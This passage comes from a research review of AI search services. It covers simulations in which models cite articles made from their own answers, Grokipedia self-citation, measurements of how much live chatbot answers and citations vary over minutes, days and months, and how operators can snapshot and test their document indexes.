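Druck and Smith also ran a control without self-authored articles, and the answers did not collapse, so repeating the question and reshuffling the documents were not enough to cause the collapse. But they give no figures for these control runs, and the control does not show which feature of the added articles mattered. Any new page that answered the question directly might have had a similar effect.

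In the second round of Replace One, one self-authored article competed with the original documents. The self-authored articles had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for AI-generated originals and 7.4% for human-written ones. AI authorship by itself made little difference. This fits the first-round results, where only 3% of these entity questions had collapsed even though about 40% of their original documents were already AI-generated.

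Self-authored articles were cited more often than originals even after Druck and Smith accounted for document quality. GPT-5.2 scored every document from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and the self-authored articles scored higher on most of them, particularly on answering the question directly. Among documents with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the citation rate was 38.2% for 75 self-authored articles and 13.3% for 118 originals. In a regression that adjusted for all eight scores, self-authored articles had an advantage of 26 percentage points, while AI-generated originals had no advantage.

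If GPT-5.2 overrates text from its own model family, this adjustment removes too much and the real advantage is larger. But the scores may also not measure how closely an article matches the answer the model is about to write. The model wrote each article from an answer that had already combined several documents, so the article could support most of the statements in a new answer to the same question, while an original page might support only some of them. A thoroughness score captures only part of this difference.

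Self-preference is therefore plausible but unproven. Druck and Smith say they can't tell whether the model favours its own style or content that agrees with what it would have answered. They suggest testing whether one model also over-cites another model's articles. If it does, the loop could occur even when people publish text from a different model than the one that later retrieves it, so the risk would be wider.

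### How closely the simulations resemble the web

The Search design is the most realistic of the three, but the model's articles are the only new documents in it. Druck and Smith left out new human writing because it would have required too many assumptions. Suppose a pool starts with ten human-written pages and gains one self-authored article per round. After 30 rounds, 75% of the pool is self-authored. If people also added two new pages per round, the share would be 30%. New human pages would probably slow the loop, but they might not stop it if the search keeps returning self-authored text, as the rapid effect of a single article in Replace One suggests.

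Search returned more self-authored passages than their share of the pool would predict. The source bias of some retrievers might contribute, but a simpler explanation is that every article was written to answer the exact question used in the search. Pages on the real web rarely match a user's question so closely.

Real publishers also change what a model writes. They combine answers from different models, add their own reporting or promote their own products. Two companies that ask the same model for the best running shoes will each want their own shoe at the top. Such edits would add variety that the simulation excludes by telling the model not to change its answer. People can also use a model's answer in their own writing. If a film critic asks ChatGPT for a list of great films and then writes the article personally, a detector would probably classify the text as human even though the model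 chose the films.

Some other choices in the study make collapse less likely. In 68 preliminary experiments, collapse was generally faster when Druck and Smith used larger passages or added the model's raw answers without turning them into articles, and they left both out of the final version. Some of the starting pages may already have been self-authored, which would reduce the measured effect. On the other hand, they stopped runs on the 844 additional questions once the checked pairs of answers had all matched for four rounds, so those runs could not become varied again later.

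Collapse was also less likely for questions whose answers initially named more entities, though the correlation (−0.34) explains only about 12% of the variation. The prompt told the model to answer from the documents, and Druck and Smith did not try prompts designed to preserve variety. They work for a search-marketing firm, so an independent replication would be especially useful. They have published their raw data, which makes the analysis easier to check.

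### Several models sharing one pool of documents

On the web, many models contribute to the same corpus. Wang and colleagues simulated this with small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The pool began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, split almost evenly among positive, neutral and negative views. At each step, every model read a random half of the pool and wrote 40 separate sentences about Bitcoin's prospects. The team then added one of each model's sentences to the pool. After 60 steps, the pool held 200 texts, 90% of them written by the models.

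The team averaged the embeddings of each model's 40 sentences and used the distances between the averages to measure how much the models differed. The combined distance fell from about 20 to about 5. At first, the Llama model predicted a stable price of around $30,000, while the DeepSeek model wrote about adoption by companies such as PayPal and Tesla. By the end, all three models gave nearly the same sentence about mainstream adoption, regulation, volatility and security.

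This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model also read more text as the experiment went on. At the start, each model read ten random posts, so one might see mostly optimistic posts and another mostly pessimistic ones. By the end, each read about 100 texts, so the mix of views would have been more similar across models even if people had written every text. The experiment also tested only one question and drew texts at random instead of ranking them.

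Wang and colleagues support the result with a mathematical proof for much simpler statistical models. Under their assumptions, the expected difference between two models shrinks to about 37% of its previous size at each step, so less than 1% remains after five steps. But the proof assumes that the pool starts with no human text and that the models themselves change at each step, which is closer to retraining than to retrieval by a fixed model. Wang and colleagues describe convergence as neither good nor bad in itself. Users want models to agree on well-supported facts, but when three models agree because they have read each other's guesses, their agreement adds no independent support.

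### Grokipedia as a source for itself and for chatbots

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is the clearest public case of an AI system citing its own writing. xAI's model Grok writes and revises the articles and chooses their sources. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) examined 1,000 Grokipedia articles, collected in September 2026, on subjects with heavily edited Wikipedia pages. It found 269 citations to Grokipedia itself, about 0.1% of all citations in the sample, in 29 of the articles, including those on Iran and Israel.

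An earlier sample of 69 articles from November 2025 contained no such citations. This does not show that self-citation increased, because if 2.9% of articles had cited Grokipedia in November too, a random sample of 69 would still have included none of them about 13% of the time. The citations in the later sample may also be fairly old. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that Grokipedia had stopped updating in April, citing an investigation by the legal site Lawfare that found suggested edits were no longer getting through review.

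The self-citations show that one step of the loop occurs outside simulations. They don't show how Grok found the pages, whether it relied on them, or whether its articles became more alike as a result. Mehdizadeh and colleagues point out that xAI has not published enough about its methods to explain the choice of sources.

Other companies' chatbots also cite Grokipedia. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* gives counts from Ahrefs, drawing on an early 2026 report by The Verge. Ahrefs found Grokipedia in over 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%, compared with about 21% for English-language Wikipedia. It also found Grokipedia in about 8,600 Gemini answers, 7,700 Microsoft Copilot answers, 567 AI Overviews and two Perplexity answers.

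Another firm, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia received only 0.01–0.02% of ChatGPT's citations. The estimates differ partly because Ahrefs counted responses and Profound counted citations, and one response can cite many pages. But even if each response had ten citations, Ahrefs' figure would be about 0.2% of citations, ten to twenty times Profound's estimate. The firms probably also used different prompts.

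The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk's Grokipedia* reports that AI tools often cite the site for niche or very specific questions. Few other pages cover such questions, so one AI-written article could strongly influence the answer even if the site's overall share of citations is small.

When ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, an OpenAI model is using text that an xAI model generated rather than its own, so these citations aren't quite the loop that Druck and Smith simulated. The Grokipedia article would become part of a longer loop if someone published ChatGPT's answer and Grok later retrieved it.

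More recent counts don't suggest that Grokipedia is becoming a dominant source. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), from the public-relations trade site Everything-PR, cites Ahrefs figures of 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia. These totals aren't directly comparable with the earlier ChatGPT counts, so they can't establish a decline. Southern's *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (2026) reports that government health, research and regulatory sites rose in ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explainer sites fell. A service that moves towards primary sources should retrieve fewer articles that repeat its own answers. Southern also reports that most answers to logged-out free users involved no search, and this loop can't affect an answer written without retrieved documents.

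### What would show the loop operating at scale

A rising share of AI-generated citations would not be enough to show that a system is reusing its own earlier answers, because most of those pages could come from other models or answer other questions. More uniform answers would not show this either, since they could reflect a real consensus, a model update or a change in how documents are ranked.

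A company that runs an AI search service could provide the most direct evidence. It could compare its stored answers with web pages that appeared later to find pages that closely follow an answer its model had already given. It could then ask a fixed model the same questions with those pages in the index and with them removed, several times each way. If the pages caused the loop, removing them would make the answers more varied or bring back entities that had dropped out. Doing this for a random sample of real questions would show how common the effect is.

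Outside researchers don't have the stored answers, but they could test whether the loop works on a live service. Liu and colleagues' experiment with 27 test articles showed that new pages can enter AI answers within days. Researchers could collect a service's answers to a few hundred obscure questions and randomly split the questions into two equal groups. They would publish articles based on the service's own answers for the first group, and articles of similar quality based on another model's answers for the second. If the service's later answers became more uniform in the first group than in the second, the likely reason would be that the first group's articles came from its own answers. A third group of questions with no new articles would show how much the answers changed for other reasons.

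## What repeated questions to live AI search services show

When a live AI search service changes its answer, an outsider usually can't tell why. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT every Monday for the best running shoe, gets the same brand three weeks in a row, and then gets a different one. The cause could be a new review, a change in how OpenAI ranks search results, a new model, or chance. Several of these can occur in the same week, and the user sees only the answer and its links.

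In the experiments with fixed models, researchers could change the corpus and keep everything else the same. With a live service, they mostly control only the question and when they ask it, although Liu and colleagues also changed a tiny part of the web by publishing and deleting test articles. Researchers therefore rely on comparisons that each rule out some possible causes of a changed answer.

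| Comparison | What it rules out | What can still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same question minutes apart | Nearly all changes to web pages and most updates by the provider | Random word choice, newly written search queries, differences between the provider's servers |
| The same question weeks apart, after subtracting the difference seen within minutes | Chance | Changed pages, a refreshed index, a new ranking rule, a new model |
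| Hashes of the cited pages | Edits to those pages | New or deleted pages elsewhere, a refreshed index, a new ranking rule, a new model |

Most of these studies use the Jaccard index to measure how similar two lists are. The index is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of different items across the two. If two answers cite five pages each and share three, they cite seven different pages, so the index is 3/7, or about 0.43. This is lower than the share of each list that also appears on the other, which here is 60%.

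### Repeats within minutes

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, measured how much answers vary when almost nothing has had time to change. In July 2026 they sent 200 questions that call for a list, such as one of robot vacuum cleaners for homes with pets, to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each service each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, for a total of 60,000 responses. Each set of 50 repeats typically took three to seven minutes.

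Two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. The lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.60. Of 1,200 combinations of question, service and country, only 65 produced the same list every time. A new brand at the top of the list in the running-shoe example is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

Pairs of answers collected several minutes apart were at least as similar as pairs collected seconds apart, so a change during the test probably didn't cause the differences. More repeats help, but the number needed depends on the question. Eight repeats almost always identified the most frequent first item when it led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was ten points or less, eight repeats identified it about half the time, and 25 repeats only about 60% of the time.

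Chance can also reverse the answer to a simple factual question. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked five AI search systems yes-or-no questions, then repeated them after five minutes and after 24 hours. A judge model classified each answer as yes, no or mixed. Google's AI Overviews first answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then five minutes later that it does. The table gives the share of questions for which the classification changed, at two temperature settings.

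| System | Temperature 0, after 5 minutes | Temperature 0, after 24 hours | Default, after 5 minutes | Default, after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, search optional | 9% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-4o Search | 16% | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Google AI Overviews | 17% | 16% | 11% | 17% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 27% | 28% | 27% | 24% |

Waiting a day instead of five minutes added an average of 0.4 percentage points at temperature 0 and two points at the default temperature. The team couldn't set the temperature for AI Overviews or GPT-4o Search, so the table's temperature 0 and default results for those systems are repeats of the same test. Even the two-point increase may be noise, because the five-minute figures for AI Overviews differ by six points between those repeats.

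Part of this variation comes from the search queries that the model writes. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, used OpenAI's API to record the queries that a ChatGPT model wrote for each question. The model wrote about four new queries each time it was asked a question. Between two runs on the same day, the Jaccard index was 0.027 for the queries and 0.15 for the cited pages. The evidence can therefore change between runs even if the corpus and the ranking rule stay the same.

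### From one day to the next

If the corpus drifted noticeably overnight, answers from consecutive days would share fewer sources than answers from the same day. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) collected both kinds of answers for *Don't Measure Once*. From 24 January to 20 March 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity 32 German questions about consumer subjects roughly once a day, from servers in Switzerland. They then asked the same questions up to ten times within 24 hours. The table gives the average Jaccard index for the sources cited and the brands named in the answers. They didn't compare brands for property sales because many of those answers named none.

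| Subject | Sources, consecutive days | Sources, within 24 hours | Brands, consecutive days | Brands, within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Property sales | 0.38 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Sporting goods | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Telecommunications | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

If two days' lists of sources are equally long, an index of 0.35 means that about half of the sources change from one day to the next, not about 65% as Schulte and colleagues describe. That is still a lot of turnover, but the index is about as low for lists collected on the same day, so chance can account for nearly all of it.

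The comparison is too rough to detect small drift, though. The brands overlapped more between days than within one day, so the two collections must differ in something besides time. The team also treated answers without sources differently. It left them out of the same-day comparison, where ChatGPT cited nothing in 57.8% of runs. In the daily comparison, it counted a pair as having no overlap if only one answer had sources. This lowers the daily figures and makes it even less likely that the sources drifted much overnight.

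Schulte is also affiliated with Aurora Intelligence, and the paper advises marketers to measure their brands' visibility repeatedly. Firms that sell such monitoring benefit if customers believe one measurement is not enough. However, *Ask Again*, by university researchers, found similar instability, so the main finding doesn't depend on Schulte and colleagues' data.

### Checking whether the cited pages had changed

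In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) tested whether edits to web pages could explain changing citations. Sielinski works for IQRush, an AI-visibility company. The study sent 200 questions on each of three subjects (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's search service every day from 3 to 11 February 2026. Each time, a program also hashed the readable text of the cited pages, as in Mansoor and colleagues' study, to detect changes since the day before.

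The citations varied a lot over the nine days. Yahoo's share of the OpenAI service's citations about multivitamins, for example, ranged from 9.2% to 16.0%. But for the five most-cited websites in each combination of subject and service, the hashes mostly stayed the same from one day to the next. Some sites changed every day, such as Runner's World in Perplexity's citations. Sielinski suspects that advertisements or time stamps changed there, not the articles, which would fit Mansoor and colleagues' finding that most detected page changes don't affect the answer.

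A second test gives stronger evidence that citations can change even when the pages haven't been edited. Sielinski sent the 200 questions about running gear every ten minutes for about four hours, too short a time for many editors to revise their shoe reviews. Runner's World's share of Gemini's citations still varied between 5.3% and 7.7%, and Tom's Guide's share on the OpenAI service varied between 9.4% and 12.5%.

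The citations may also have drifted over the nine days, beyond chance variation. Sielinski ranked the websites by their share of citations and compared the rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is the same. For Gemini's citations about bird feeders, the average was 0.87 between consecutive days but only 0.69 between the first day and the last. If the differences were due only to chance, days further apart should be about as similar as consecutive ones. The tests found such drift in five of the nine combinations of subject and service, and the OpenAI service's data were too noisy to tell. An unusual first day could explain part of the bird-feeder result, since National Geographic had about 3% of the citations that day and almost none afterwards.

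Sielinski concludes that the variation comes from the services, not the content. This is convincing for the ten-minute repeats but less so for the nine-day drift, because the hashes cover only pages that a service cited. A new bird-feeder guide could displace an old one without changing the old one's hash. The hashes are also of the live pages, not the copies in the service's index, so they don't detect a delayed refresh of those copies. Unchanged hashes therefore rule out edits to the cited pages during the test, but not other kinds of corpus drift.

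### Over two months or more

Longer gaps between measurements produce larger differences. Kirsten and colleagues sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to the AI systems in July and August 2025, then again in September. The links in Google's ordinary results had a Jaccard index of 0.45 between the two rounds, compared with 0.18 for links in AI Overviews.

The ordinary results are a partial control, because both products belong to Google and draw on the same changing web. If changes to the web affected both equally, they couldn't explain why AI Overviews lost so much more overlap. But the overviews cite many pages outside the top 100 ordinary results, and those pages might appear and disappear more often. Kirsten and colleagues also didn't measure how many links two AI Overviews share when generated minutes apart, so the 0.18 can't be corrected for random variation between runs.

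Chen and Koudas came closer to separating chance from drift. From 24 June to 21 September 2026, they sent 651 questions about US home internet service to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity models once a day, and collected 143,249 answers with 396,188 citations. They gathered the data with a monitoring platform that they run and describe as academic. The questions were written for an internet provider that uses the platform. The researchers also thank the company ktau.ai for help with the data.

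Chen and Koudas compared how often the services cited different pages of the same website. An internet provider's prices page might receive 200 citations in two weeks while its routers page receives five. If the prices page stays far ahead in the next two weeks, that difference is repeatable. They divided the period into six two-week windows and calculated how much of this variation within websites any two windows shared.

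| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable inside a two-week window | 63–67% | 63–67% | 63–67% |
| Still shared two weeks later | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Still shared ten weeks later | 14% | 29% | 0% |
| Answers with no citation at all | 30.8% | 15.6% | 95.8% |

The first row shows how much is left after chance variation within a window. Dividing the later figures by it shows that a little over a fifth of ChatGPT's repeatable pattern lasted ten weeks, and a little under half of Gemini's. The loss is far too large to be explained by the randomness of single answers. Any two answers from the same day may share few pages, but the two-week totals average out most of that noise.

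The ten-week figures are less certain than the two-week ones. Only one pair of the six windows, the first and last, is ten weeks apart. Gemini answered only some of the questions until 25 July, so its first window contains less data. Perplexity's 0% is based on the roughly 4% of its answers that cited anything. The averages also can't show whether the pattern faded gradually or changed abruptly at some point in the summer.

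### What could have caused the drift

Chen and Koudas traced much of the variation to the search stage. After the 90 days, they sent all the questions again on 11 days up to 7 October and recorded which pages ChatGPT's search returned. The model consulted about 26 pages per question and cited about three. All 22,315 pages it cited came from its search results, so a page that drops out of those results also loses its citation.

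The later search results also matched recent citations better than old ones. How often the search returned a page and how high it ranked the page explained 42% of the within-website variation in citations from the last days of collection, but only 14% of the variation from the first two weeks. The search results had evidently changed over the summer along with the citations.

This narrows down where the drift arose but doesn't identify its cause. The search results could have changed because of changed pages, a refreshed index, a new ranking rule, or a model update that led to different queries. Chen and Koudas requested the same model by name throughout, but the provider could still have updated it without notice. They also downloaded each cited page only once, after the collection had ended, so they couldn't check for edits as Sielinski did.

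Corpus drift probably contributed, because nearly three months is long enough for companies to change their prices and for reviewers to publish new comparisons. Researchers can't estimate its contribution from any of these studies, because they would need dated copies of what the service could retrieve, and only the provider has those.

### The sudden drops in ChatGPT's citations

Some citation changes are too abrupt to look like the result of ordinary publishing. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 16 November 2026) reported that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings held steady. Google normally announces its core updates, which are broad changes to its ranking. The comparison in the title suggests that OpenAI made a similar change without announcing it.

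The steady Google rankings are some evidence that the publishers did not delete or ruin their pages, because Google would probably have ranked those pages lower as well. But a publisher can block OpenAI's search crawler while allowing Google's, which would remove its pages from ChatGPT's corpus without lowering their rank in Google.

Google's rankings may also be a poor guide to what ChatGPT retrieves. According to Search Engine Journal's *Are Citations In AI Search Affected By Google Organic Visibility Changes?* from February 2026, industry reports suggest that ChatGPT uses Google's results, but nobody has officially confirmed it. When Chen and Koudas ran ChatGPT's own search queries through Google, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50, though about half came from a site that did appear there. A publisher can evidently do well in one system and badly in the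 other even when neither has changed.

"Up to 90%" also describes the largest fall, not the typical one. Its meaning depends on whether it refers to a publisher's number of citations or its share of all citations. If ChatGPT starts citing three pages per answer instead of six, the average publisher loses half its citations even though its share stays the same. The number of sources per ChatGPT answer had already dropped sharply twice that year, on 8 March and 19 April, and then recovered, according to the search-data firm seoClarity. The March drop fell within the period that Schulte and colleagues were measuring.

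An earlier drop in citations of Reddit is better documented. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports figures from Promptwatch, a firm that monitors AI citations. Reddit averaged 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations from 18 July to 7 August 2026. Its share was below 1% by 14 August and then averaged 0.52%, a fall of 86%. Reddit's citations in Google's AI Overviews fell by only 11%.

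The cause was probably specific to ChatGPT or to how Promptwatch collected its data. Reddit didn't lose most of its content in one week, and a mass deletion would have affected Google's overviews too. Promptwatch's co-founder, Klaas Foppen, thinks the obvious explanation is a change in how ChatGPT chooses sources, but can't rule out a fault in the data collection.

Chen and Koudas's search records from repeat runs, made weeks after the drop, show that ChatGPT's search still often returned Reddit threads, but the model rarely cited them. A Reddit thread had about 0.3 times the odds of being cited compared with other results at the same rank. This suggests that the threads were still in the corpus but the model was choosing other sources. However, the runs used a small model through the programming interface, which may behave differently from the ChatGPT app, and there are no such records from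 before August for comparison.

Other services have had similar shifts. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the share of Gemini's responses citing YouTube fell from 18% in February 2026 to 3%. According to the agency's *Gemini Citations Decreased 23pp*, Gemini changed the structure of its responses at the same time. A new answer format can reduce the number of links even if the model reads the same pages.

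In 2025, ChatGPT's citations appeared to move towards a few large sites. Profound, another firm that sells AI-visibility services, found that visits from ChatGPT to other websites fell by 52% between July and August while citations to Wikipedia, Reddit and TechRadar rose by 53%, according to AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*. Reddit therefore gained that August and lost most of its share the following August, although it remained one of the largest discussion sites on the web throughout.

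Southern (2026) reports in *AI Citations* that most AI citations that disappear return later. A publisher who rewrites a page as soon as it loses a citation may therefore credit the rewrite for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

### Whether the answers changed too

A service can give the same answer while citing different pages, because many pages contain the same facts, and it can also change its answer while citing the same pages. In *Ask Again*, answers that shared more source websites were only slightly more alike. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between shared websites and similarity was 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.06 for Gemini and 0.10 for Perplexity, so shared websites explained at most about 1% of the variation in how similar the answers were.

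Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also compared pairs of ChatGPT answers that used the same search query and cited the same websites. These pairs scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical lists and the top of the list counts most. Pairs with the same query but different websites scored 0.77, and ChatGPT's average over all its answers was 0.73. Citations are an incomplete record of the evidence, because a service may read pages that it doesn't cite, and two answers can cite different pages of the same website. Even so, tracking citations is a poor way to detect changed answers.

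Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the main concepts for each query, then measured what fraction of them each answer mentioned. Over two months, this fraction stayed largely stable, although most of the links had changed. The answers therefore remained about equally broad, but they may not have said the same things. An answer that mentions seven of ten concepts in July and a partly different seven in September has the same coverage both times.

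Chen and Koudas's data suggest that brand recommendations can stay fairly steady while citations drift. When answers to a question named the same two brands, the same one came first in 78–81% of them over the 90 days. This is probably because the model learned about the large internet providers in training. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question hadn't named, no cited page named that brand. Whether ChatGPT names a little-known brand depends more on what the search finds. In a second set of questions, about small software vendors, a cited outside page that named a vendor multiplied the odds of ChatGPT naming it by about 40, compared with about four for the internet providers. Corpus drift should therefore change recommendations of obscure products more than those of famous ones.

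Nobody has yet shown how much a live service's answers drift beyond chance over several weeks. The repeated yes-or-no questions cover only a day, *Ask Again* covers only minutes, and Chen and Koudas calculated drift for citations but not for answers. However, they collected data daily and have released it, so someone could make a first estimate by subtracting the disagreement between answers one day apart from the disagreement between answers ten weeks apart, as Ning and Li did with repeats on the same snapshot. The estimate would include the effects of changes to the model and the ranking as well as to the corpus, but it would show whether users had received different answers and not just different links.

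## What operators can control, and what no one controls

A company that answers questions from its own documents can control most changes to its corpus, but one that pays for an outside web search service can mostly only record the changes. Nobody controls what the web as a whole contains.

### Companies that own their documents

Before each update, an operator can save a snapshot of the documents and the index, with a hash that lets anyone check later that the copy is unaltered. *CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, identifies its Wikipedia copy by date, which is enough for a public collection but not for a private one, which needs the hash. *LENS* (2026), which compared search systems on changing collections, used hashes to make sure every system answered the same questions from byte-identical corpora.

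The operator also has to save the settings that produced the index. Microsoft recommends using one embedding model and one method of splitting documents into passages for each index, storing a version label with each passage, and rebuilding the whole index if the model or the method changes. An operator who saves only the documents could rebuild the index with different settings and retrieve different passages from the same text.

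Storage is unlikely to be the main cost of keeping old copies of an index. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a keyword index of 553 million web documents that takes up 559 GB, or about one kilobyte per document. At that rate, a company with a million documents could keep daily copies of its index for a year in about 370 GB. Longer documents, embeddings and the original files would add to this.

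If an update makes answers worse, the operator can roll back to the previous snapshot while someone finds the cause. But a rollback also undoes the good changes. If a faulty import arrived on the same day as the new leave policy, rolling back restores the old five-day rule. A rollback can also bring back a file that the company deleted for legal reasons, so the operator needs a list of deletions to reapply to any snapshot it restores.

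The same list helps find leftover copies. After each deletion, someone can search the index for a distinctive sentence from the deleted file. The search takes a minute and finds exact copies, but it misses reworded ones, such as an FAQ page that an assistant drafted from the old policy.

A company can also name an owner for each document and set a date by which the owner must confirm that it is still correct. If nobody does, the indexer drops the document or adds a warning. This mostly takes staff time. Reviewing 5,000 documents for ten minutes each per year would take over 800 hours. The system can still use a rule that ended before its document's review date, and it can lose a valid document because the owner has left the company.

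### Testing an update before release

Ning and Li argue that rebuilding an index can amount to a "behavioral release", even when the model and programming interface stay the same. They recommend measuring excess answer churn between the old and new snapshots, as in their experiment, before users see the new one. The operator should choose the questions without looking at the answers, and keep replies such as "UNKNOWN", because repeating only disappointing runs would distort the estimate of chance variation. They also recommend reviewing important changes by hand before deciding whether to release the new snapshot.

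They set no general pass mark, because a changed answer may be a correction. Their study measured churn but did not test whether this procedure improves release decisions.

The test also has to be large enough. If a share *p* of all questions flips from one stable answer to another, a random test of *n* questions misses every flip with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

In the experiment, 10% of the Natural Questions items and 2.5% of the TriviaQA items flipped. The table applies the formula to both rates.

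| Questions in the test | Chance of missing every flip, if 10% flip | Chance of missing every flip, if 2.5% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 28% |
| 120 | Under 0.001% | 5% |

Seeing no flips in a small test is therefore weak evidence that answers are stable. Even if 5.8% of all questions flipped, a 50-question test would contain no flips one time in twenty. A 120-question test is more reliable, but with two answers per question on each of two snapshots, it requires 480 answers.

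A test can find some flips and still miss the one that matters most. Suppose employees ask 5,000 different questions, and only the one about claiming carried-over leave now gets a harmful answer. A random test of 50 questions has a 1% chance of including it. The operator can add high-stakes questions to the test. It can also run retrieval alone for all 5,000, which takes much less compute than generating answers, and test only the questions whose evidence changed. If the model receives the same passages in the same order, the corpus can't have altered the answer. Skipping those questions saves a lot of work after a small update but none after a very large one, such as Ning and Li's sevenfold expansion, which changed the evidence for every question.

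### When the expected answers go out of date

Operators can compare two snapshots without an answer key, but they need one to measure correctness. If the key still lists "five" after the new leave policy takes effect, an operator who trusts the score might roll back a good update. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, raises the same objection to testing on the live web, where changes in the underlying data make the expected results unreliable.

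Operators can store each expected answer with the passages that support it and re-check the answer whenever one of those passages changes or disappears. This check misses a new document that overrides an old one without altering it, such as a short email that ends a benefit, so someone who knows the subject still has to review the important answers when the rules change.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had to do this kind of checking on a large scale when they moved questions from four test sets to their corpus of 553 million documents. AI agents and a human reviewer checked whether the new corpus supported each question and its answer. Of the 423 questions in the final set, 243 needed no change, 157 needed new wording and 23 needed a different answer. An ordinary update would invalidate far fewer questions, because most of the old documents would still be there.

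### Companies that rent web search

An operator who rents web search can save the exact text the model received for each question. Saving only the links is not enough, because a page may later change, move, disappear or become blocked. For this reason, *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark for long web searches, includes excerpts of the pages its agents cited. With eight passages of at most 1,200 characters each, as in the FineWeb experiment, the log grows by at most about 10 kilobytes per question, or one gigabyte for 100,000 questions.

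Operators can't tell from a log why a page was missing from the results. Some services, such as Microsoft's replacement for the Bing Search APIs, make logging impossible.

The operator can also ask a fixed list of test questions every day, several times each, and look for changes larger than the usual variation. The tests alone don't identify what changed, but combining them with the log can narrow down the cause. For example, if an answer changed between March and June, the operator can give the model the saved March passages again with the same prompt. If the model still gives the March answer, the new passages probably caused the change. If it gives the June answer, the model or its settings probably changed. This test can't distinguish an edited page from a new ranking rule, because both change the passages the model receives.

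Restricting the sources reduces the number of pages that can affect an answer. A travel app could accept ticket prices only from museums' own websites, which would exclude old prices repeated on blogs. But someone has to maintain the list of approved sites, and the app would have no answer for a museum whose site isn't on it. Approved sites can still contain errors, and their addresses can change owners, as CGS.org did.

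### Why a date filter does not bring back the old web

An operator who saved nothing in March might try to reconstruct that month's results with a search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters with about 390 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The researchers limited Google and DuckDuckGo searches to pages from before each question opened, collected roughly 100 pages per question, and had a language model check them for information from after that date.

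For 71% of questions, Google returned at least one page with later information that strongly pointed to the outcome, and for 41% it returned at least one page that gave the answer outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. These percentages are approximate because the judge model gave the same score as people on only 76% of 134 test documents, but the problem is clearly common.

The filters fail mainly because old pages keep changing. A missile database from 2017 included launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had not changed, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some dates were wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) adds a stock-price page, whose address and date in the search engine stay the same while its table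 grows every day.

Archived copies avoid most of this. The search service in *OWE-Bench* returns only stored pages. In one check, it returned none of 1,100 items created after the chosen cutoff date. In another, 4 of 600 search sessions returned content that was too recent or impossible to date.

Archives also have gaps. The news archive in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) misses some websites, so its search tool also uses a live search engine. The tool replaces each Wikipedia page with its last revision before the cutoff, and a language model checks whether the text of other pages was public by then. The tool also discards the search engine's titles and summaries, because the engine generates them today and they can reflect later events. An operator can avoid most of this work by saving important pages as they are retrieved, but has to guess which pages will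 matter.

### Frozen test collections and current facts

Researchers who test search agents also have to choose between a fixed corpus and a current one. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out that an unchanged agent's score on the live web can change because the search service or the available pages have changed.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The team started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. They used OpenAI's o3 model to search for pages supporting each known answer, but it returned no usable evidence for 124 questions. They dropped another 137 because they could not download at least one of the necessary pages. Fourteen students then checked the remaining 1,005 questions, and 830 passed. The checking took over 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question.

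To make the search harder, the team also broke each question into simpler ones and added pages that Google returned for those. Because the documents were fixed, the team could measure the retriever's contribution separately. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with an embedding retriever. On the live web, some of that difference could have come from pages changing between the two runs.

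Some of the lost questions can be recovered. *UniACE* (2026) used search agents to look for current pages that could support BrowseComp questions whose original pages had expired or become inaccessible, then added those pages to a fixed corpus.

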